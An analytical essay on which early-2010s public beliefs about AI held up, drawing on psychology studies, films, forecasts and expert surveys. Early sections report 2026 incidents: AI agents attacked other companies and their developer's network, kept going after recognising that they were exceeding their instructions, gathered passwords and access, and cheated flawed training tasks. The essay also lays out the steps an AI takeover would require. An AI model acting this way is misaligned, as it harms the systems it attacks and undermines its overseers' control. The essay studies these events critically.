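The companies have since done much of what *Popular Science* found absurd in 2015. OpenAI now uses stricter isolation for risky tests, and it wants monitoring that can eventually shut down a misbehaving system automatically. It also paused part of the training of its newest models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had temporarily stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and called for a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down.

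### How governments responded

The European Union already had a law that might apply, the AI Act. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't comply up to 3% of yearly sales. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report for this, and adds that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers these tests.

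In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If the exemption does apply, the law's largest gap may be at the stage when developers know least about what a model will do.

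The United States had no comparable federal law. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* reports that Hawley called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests. Three weeks later, the subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI, where METR's president, Chris Painter, testified. By early December, neither the EU nor the US had penalised either company.

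### Three claims inside one fear

The fear of losing control combines at least three claims, and the events of 2026 bear on them very differently.

The claim that AI systems can act against their makers' wishes has held up. OpenAI's agents attacked another company and OpenAI's own network, which OpenAI did not want. Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence because it had told its models to hack something, but Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after correctly identifying it as real. As with the belief about self-aware robots, the mechanism differed from the one in films. Anthropic suspects that part of the cause was flawed training tasks that a model could pass by cheating.

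The claim that people can lose control of AI systems for a time has also held, but only for particular systems and short periods, and nobody has lost control of AI in general. People can't reliably stop a system if they don't know what it is doing, so OpenAI's failure to watch its agents counts as a loss of control even if it could have stopped them at any moment. OpenAI's staff also tried to correct the problem in early July, but the agents were back on the internet within days.

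The claim that AI will end humanity is undecided. It has no date, and no one would be alive to confirm it if it came true. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence against it. If the risk had been 1% a year since Hawking's warning in 2014, the chance of surviving the next twelve years would have been 0.99¹², or about 89%. Someone who first thought "no risk" and "1% a year" equally likely should now put the chance that there is a risk at 47% instead of 50%. Even that change is too large, because the systems of 2014 could not have ended humanity, so surviving them is not evidence about the risk from stronger ones.

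Better evidence would come from the steps that would have to happen first, each of which researchers can test for. An AI system would need an aim that conflicts with human survival and lasts beyond a single task. It would have to hide that aim or resist correction, keep running without its developers' help, and have some means of killing or permanently overpowering people everywhere. Anthropic found that its models pursued nothing beyond their tasks and did not evade oversight, which is evidence against the claim for now. OpenAI's findings are less reassuring, because some of its agents drifted from their tasks towards gathering access and passwords for the group. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but that judgement covered only one company's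 models at one date.

The claim would become more plausible if an agent kept operating after its developers understood what it was doing and tried to shut it down, especially if it was pursuing a lasting goal of its own. It would become less plausible if the rate of serious misbehaviour kept falling as models grew more capable, and if researchers could predict that behaviour before release. They could not in 2026, when Anthropic's own testing did not reveal that Mythos 5 had faults this serious.

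## Why some beliefs lasted and others failed

The fear of losing control of AI has aged better than most popular ideas about AI from the early 2010s. The beliefs that machines cannot learn, that serious AI needs a quantum computer, and that only a robot could be dangerous have all failed. The difference has several possible explanations, and under some of them the people who turned out to be right deserve very little credit.

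### Many routes to one outcome

A prediction that something will happen is usually more likely to be right than a prediction of how it will happen, because most outcomes can come about in several ways. Suppose AI could cause serious trouble in five independent ways, each with a 20% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Someone who predicts trouble without saying how is then more than three times as likely to be right as someone who predicts one particular way.

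People tend to think a prediction is more likely when it includes a specific cause. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year, and another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The typical estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake, even though an earthquake is only one way to get a flood. A cause makes an outcome easier to picture. A self-aware robot may likewise have made trouble from AI seem more likely, even though adding it made the prediction less likely to be right.

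The same arithmetic works against predictions that something will never happen, because they hold only if every route to it fails. In the example, the chance of every route failing is only 33%. The failed beliefs about art and comforting words fit this pattern, because training on human writing turned out to be another route to both. So do the beliefs that AI would need self-awareness to turn on people, a body to do harm, or quantum hardware to become powerful, since none of these turned out to be necessary.

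Most of the lasting beliefs about outcomes have not come true. The belief that AI systems would sometimes act against their makers' wishes did come true. The British forecast of fewer jobs within ten years failed on a plain reading, and the beliefs about wider job losses, human extinction and full AI within a lifetime are still undecided.

### Extending familiar technology

People often imagine future technology as a better version of what they already have. Brooks (2017), an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks on mistakes in predicting AI, gives examples from fiction. In *Blade Runner*, a detective uses a pay phone to call an android that is almost indistinguishable from a human. In two *Star Trek* series made between 1986 and 1999, the crews of the far future carry large files by hand.

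In 2012 most people knew computers as machines that ran programs somebody had written, and robots as mechanical arms in car factories. Many expected roughly what those examples suggested, that future machines would follow instructions, never learn, and take over factory work well before office work. Most of that was wrong. Extending past experience misled experts too. Rémi Coulom guessed that computers would need perhaps ten more years to beat the best human players at Go, which was a reasonable extension of the progress that programs like his own had been making.

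Predicting risks from a familiar technology works when that technology is the one that develops. For example, armed drones were already flying in 2015, and the worry that they would one day choose their own targets was well founded.

Two beliefs don't fit this explanation. People who thought AI would need a quantum computer were not extending something familiar, because hardly anyone had seen one. Most Americans in 2014 thought they would probably live to see full AI, even though YouGov's example of existing AI was a phone that guesses the next word of a text message. Extending that example would have given an excellent forecast, since language models are also trained to predict the next word.

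### Reading minds into machines

Some beliefs about AI may come from how people judge whether something has a mind. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) had visitors to a website compare 13 characters in pairs, including a baby, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey used one question for all 78 pairs, such as which character was more able to feel pain.

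The researchers used 2,399 completed surveys to work out which of 18 mental capacities went together. Two dimensions, which they called "experience" and "agency", accounted for nearly all the variation. Experience covered 11 capacities, including hunger, fear, pain and consciousness. Agency covered seven, including planning, memory and self-control. A character could have a lot of one and little of the other, and people gave God a lot of agency but little experience.

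Agency and experience also correlated with different moral judgements. The more agency a character seemed to have, the more people thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). People also thought it would be more painful to harm a character that seemed to have more experience (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). The respondents were volunteers and the correlations are based on only 13 characters, but later experiments also found different effects for the two dimensions. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* reports that people playing money games with bots were more generous to bots that seemed able to feel and more trusting of bots that seemed able to plan.

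So people can easily imagine a machine that plans but feels nothing, yet they think the dangerous machine is the conscious one. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, help explain why. They showed about 120 people a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar, filmed either from the front, showing its lifelike face, or from behind, showing only its wiring. On a scale from 1 to 5, average unease was 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring. People who thought Kaspar could feel were more uneasy, but whether they thought it could plan made no difference.

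In the second experiment, which did not use a face, 45 people read about a supercomputer that was merely powerful, could plan and act by itself, or could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. In the third, 44 people read about a man who was normal, could not plan, or could not feel. The table gives their average unease.

| Subject | Ordinary version | Changed ability to plan | Changed ability to feel |
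|---|---|---|---|
| Computer that gains the ability | 1.22 | 1.36 | 3.27 |
| Man who lacks the ability | 1.88 | 1.98 | 2.88 |

Gray and Wegner concluded that people are happy for robots to do things but not to feel things. If so, people are uneasy about the wrong kind of machine, because the trouble in 2026 came from what AI agents planned and did. But only about 15 people read each description of the computer in the study, and feeling unnerved by a machine is different from thinking it will hurt you. Gray and Wegner also noted that monkeys react badly to almost-lifelike faces, which suggests that ideas about minds are not the only cause of the unease.

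A much larger set of experiments measured perceived harm and had a different result. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) described an imaginary AI assistant to 2,702 people. Depending on the version, the assistant chose its own goals, had feelings, did both or did neither. Overall, autonomy made AI seem more threatening than sentience did. The effects were modest. In the two experiments that tested autonomy and sentience separately, each raised perceived harm by about half a point on a seven-point scale, so the overall difference must come mainly from the later experiments, which varied both at once.

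Pauketat and colleagues also found that people who read that Corion had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who read that it had no feelings, although neither description was about autonomy. This helps to explain the story of the robot that wakes up. If people assume that a machine with feelings will also act for itself, they can easily come to expect a conscious machine to rebel.

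People don't seem to attribute much feeling to the AI they already know. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Ladak, Wilks and colleagues asked 975 Americans to rate AI systems, animals, objects and people. ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock for its ability to feel pleasure and pain. Yet respondents held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

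Mind perception therefore explains fairly well why people linked consciousness to danger, including Searle's reassuring version of that link. It may also explain why people thought empathy was safe from automation, since it's natural to assume a machine without feelings can't write as if it had them. It doesn't explain the quantum belief or the forecasts about factory workers.

### The influence of films

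Many people blame films for the public's ideas about AI. Plenty of evidence shows that people watch such films and associate them with AI. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) quotes a study in which most participants, asked about AI, described watching science fiction. In a survey cited by *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, a category that covers much more than science fiction films.

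Other evidence suggests that fiction had a smaller influence. Hardly anyone in the British survey by Cave and colleagues mentioned it when describing AI. In the same survey, 44% were familiar with the idea of computers becoming more powerful than people, while 55% had heard that AI might replace people in jobs and relationships, and 53% that it might make everyday life easier. If films were the main source of people's ideas about AI, the most familiar idea should have been the usual film plot, in which computers become more powerful than people.

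Few studies have measured whether films change what people believe, and two that did had conflicting results. In 2018 Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. In 2016 Shyam Sundar and colleagues surveyed 379 older Americans and found that those who remembered more robots from films were less anxious about robots. People in both studies had chosen what to watch, so their existing attitudes may have influenced which films they saw. No known experiment has randomly assigned people to watch such films or not and checked their beliefs about AI years later.

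The films also portrayed AI risk better than their reputation suggests. The villain of *I, Robot*, the favourite in the 2016 CBS poll, is a central computer that takes over through a fleet of networked robots. That is closer to how software can do harm than a single angry robot is. Sceptics may have paid too much attention to films. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) said that critics often attacked film plots as if they were the scientific arguments about advanced AI.

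### Too vague to fail

The surviving beliefs may have been too vague for events to refute. None of the undecided warnings has a date. The two predictions of trouble that did have one, in *Terminator 2* and the British jobs poll, both failed. Brooks warned in 2017 that nobody can refute claims about an imagined technology so advanced that it might as well be magic.

Brooks's own forecasts show how hard it is to avoid this problem. In January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given date, so they are correct even if the event never happens. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) counted two of them as correct 18 months early because nobody was close to building the robots they described. One of the robots would help elderly people wash, use the toilet and get out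 of bed.

Brooks has also added a category called "hemming and hawing" for technology that seems to have arrived but isn't what companies promised. His main example is the driverless taxi that gets help from remote staff. The category is a sensible way to treat messy results, but it also lets the forecaster decide afterwards what he meant. Vague popular beliefs last because they allow the same freedom.

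### Opinions made on the spot

Some of the public's beliefs may hardly have existed until a pollster asked about them. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. There was no such act, but about a third gave an opinion. When interviewers began by asking whether people had an opinion on the matter, the share dropped to about a tenth or less. *The Washington Post* asked about the invented act again in 1995, and 43% gave an opinion.

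Monmouth's 2015 poll may have had the same problem. Thirty-five percent of respondents had heard nothing about recent developments in AI, but only 4% said they did not know whether AI would do more good or harm. At least 31% of the sample therefore judged AI without having heard about those developments. Their answers may still have meant something, because interviewers had just told them what AI was. Some probably answered from their general attitude to technology, much as people in Cincinnati may have answered from their attitude to government.

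As a precaution, Cave and colleagues asked no further questions of the 15% who had not heard of AI or weren't sure. Fear of powerful computers was still common among the rest, so it can't have come only from people hearing of AI for the first time. Even if some respondents invented opinions, that would affect how many people seemed to hold a belief, not whether the belief was true.

### How much luck could explain

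With so few beliefs, luck alone could produce a respectable record. If eight yes-or-no beliefs each had an even chance of coming true, independently of the others, five or more would come true 36% of the time (93 of 256 possible combinations). Seven or more would be harder to attribute to luck, since that would happen only 3.5% of the time (9 of 256).

Of the four best-known beliefs, those about learning, quantum computers and robot bodies failed, while the one about self-aware robots held only on its weaker reading. Four beliefs are too few to show much about why some lasted and others failed. If each had an even chance of failing, at least three of the four would fail 31% of the time.

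Most of these beliefs failed because of one surprise in computer science, the success of deep learning. It refuted the belief that machines cannot learn and made quantum hardware unnecessary for AI. It also let machines write poems and comforting messages, and it exposed translators to AI before dishwashers. Because the failures share a cause, they are closer to one test of the public's judgement than to several.

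### Brooks's seven mistakes

If ignorance was the main reason the public was wrong, specialists should have been much more accurate. Brooks had worked in AI for over forty years when he listed seven mistakes he thought others were making.

| Mistake | Brooks's point in 2017 | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over- and underestimating | People expect too much of a technology soon and too little later | Too loose to check |
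| Imagining magic | Nobody can refute claims about a technology with no known limits | Still sound |
| Confusing performance with competence | Skill at one task doesn't imply the related skills a person would have | Sound, but his examples are out of date |
| Words with many meanings | A machine that "learns" does not learn as people do | Still true of most products |
| Expecting exponential growth | Rapid progress can stop suddenly | It has not stopped yet |
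| Film scenarios | Dangerous AI would not appear suddenly in an otherwise unchanged world | Milder misbehaviour did come first |
| Speed of deployment | New technology takes decades to spread | Right for robots and cars, wrong for chatbots |

Brooks illustrated the gap between performance and competence with software that could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" but could not answer whether a person can eat a Frisbee. He also wrote that no program understood a page of code as well as a student after a month of classes. Both statements were true at the time, but by 2023 chatbots could answer the Frisbee question and explain a page of code, so these weaknesses were poor evidence that human-level AI was very far away. His warning about the gap still applies, since a model that can do research-level mathematics may be bad at planning a research project.

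Brooks's best example of misplaced faith in exponential growth was the iPod. The storage that $400 bought doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have meant about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the top iPhone that year had 256, because most people already had room for all their music. Brooks thought the success of deep learning was also an isolated event that nobody should extrapolate from. So far, extrapolation would have been more accurate, at least for the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, but that growth could stop too.

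Brooks was most dismissive of the paperclip machine. He argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand that it was causing problems for people. The break-ins of 2026 undermine that reassurance, because some of OpenAI's agents noted that they were probably exceeding their instructions and carried on anyway.

Brooks's predictions about physical machines, which he has spent his career building, held up better than his predictions about software. He wrote that driverless cars might take four to six decades from a 1987 test on a German motorway to come into real use. Waymo opened its service to the public 33 years after that test, but in 2025 it still covered only five major American cities. Brooks may have been extrapolating from the technology he knew best, which was a poor guide to software.

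In 2018, Brooks predicted that a widely accepted "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, but he didn't specify a mechanism. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts language models as that next big thing, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. The score is generous because language models are themselves a form of deep learning.

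### What researchers thought the public had wrong

For AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 74 machine-learning researchers described the public's most important misunderstandings about AI risk. The most common answer, given by 13, was that people underestimated how far away general AI was at the current rate of progress. Ten said people overestimated what AI could already do, and nine said people underestimated how far it was from handling open-ended tasks.

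In *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?* (2017), Katja Grace, who had helped run the survey, treated these as one view: AI worked only on well-specified problems, and nobody knew how to make it general. She tentatively concluded that general AI was probably further off than she had thought. That revision now seems to have been in the wrong direction. The researchers still have a point about open-ended work, but a single language model can now do a wide range of tasks that once needed separate programs.

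The researchers' other complaints have aged unevenly. Five objected to the idea that AI would go outside its programming, but trained models now behave in ways nobody programmed. Eleven objected that people expected AI to control or fight humans. AI doesn't control humans, but some agents have acted against their developers. Six complained that people expected AI to be human-like or sentient, and they still have a reasonable case because nobody has shown that any system has experiences. Only two thought people were overestimating the distance to strong AI, and their complaint seems to have held up best.

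It isn't clear whom the researchers were criticising. Grace pointed out that the question covered both Stuart Russell's technical worries and reporters' stories about killer robots. She also suspected the researchers assumed that people worried about AI expected it to become dangerous soon, when many were worried about something decades away.

The researchers got the order of progress wrong, much as the public did. Their median forecast gave robots an even chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as shop staff by about 2022. It gave AI an even chance of matching the best students in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, by 2051. AI reached the Putnam standard in 2025, while there is still no good evidence of a robot that folds as fast as shop staff. But the researchers were right about school history essays, which they expected AI to write well by about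 2023.

Experts weren't clearly better than the public at predicting when human-level AI would arrive. According to GovAI, the median AI expert in Toby Walsh's 2017 survey gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2061, and the median non-expert by 2039. If it arrives before 2050, the non-experts will have been closer, but that wouldn't mean they understood AI better. Armstrong and Sotala's point about forecasters who never learn whether they were right applies to both groups.

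More recently, experts have expected more from AI than the public has. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments. On average, the experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave less weight to risk when judging whether a development was good overall, so the disagreement is partly about values, and more knowledge of AI would not settle that part.

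### Which explanations fit

People's habit of extrapolating from familiar technology explains more of the failures than anything else. It accounts for the beliefs about programming and the order of automation, as well as some of the experts' mistakes, which ignorance alone can't explain. It doesn't explain the quantum belief, which probably came more from news coverage of a few companies.

Films and mind perception could each explain the belief that conscious machines will rebel, and we can't tell from the evidence which one does. The word "robot" comes from a 1920 play by Karel Čapek in which robots revolt, so the story is older than any of the films people blame. Audiences may have learned from such stories to fear machines that feel, or writers may have kept telling them because the idea of such machines already made people uneasy.

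It is also hard to tell whether the broad warnings lasted because the harm could come about in many ways or because they were too vague to be proved wrong. A fair test would need popular beliefs that specified an outcome and a date but no mechanism, and that were recorded before anyone knew the result. The British jobs forecast comes closest. It failed, which slightly favours the vagueness explanation, but one forecast about jobs in one country is too little evidence to settle the question.
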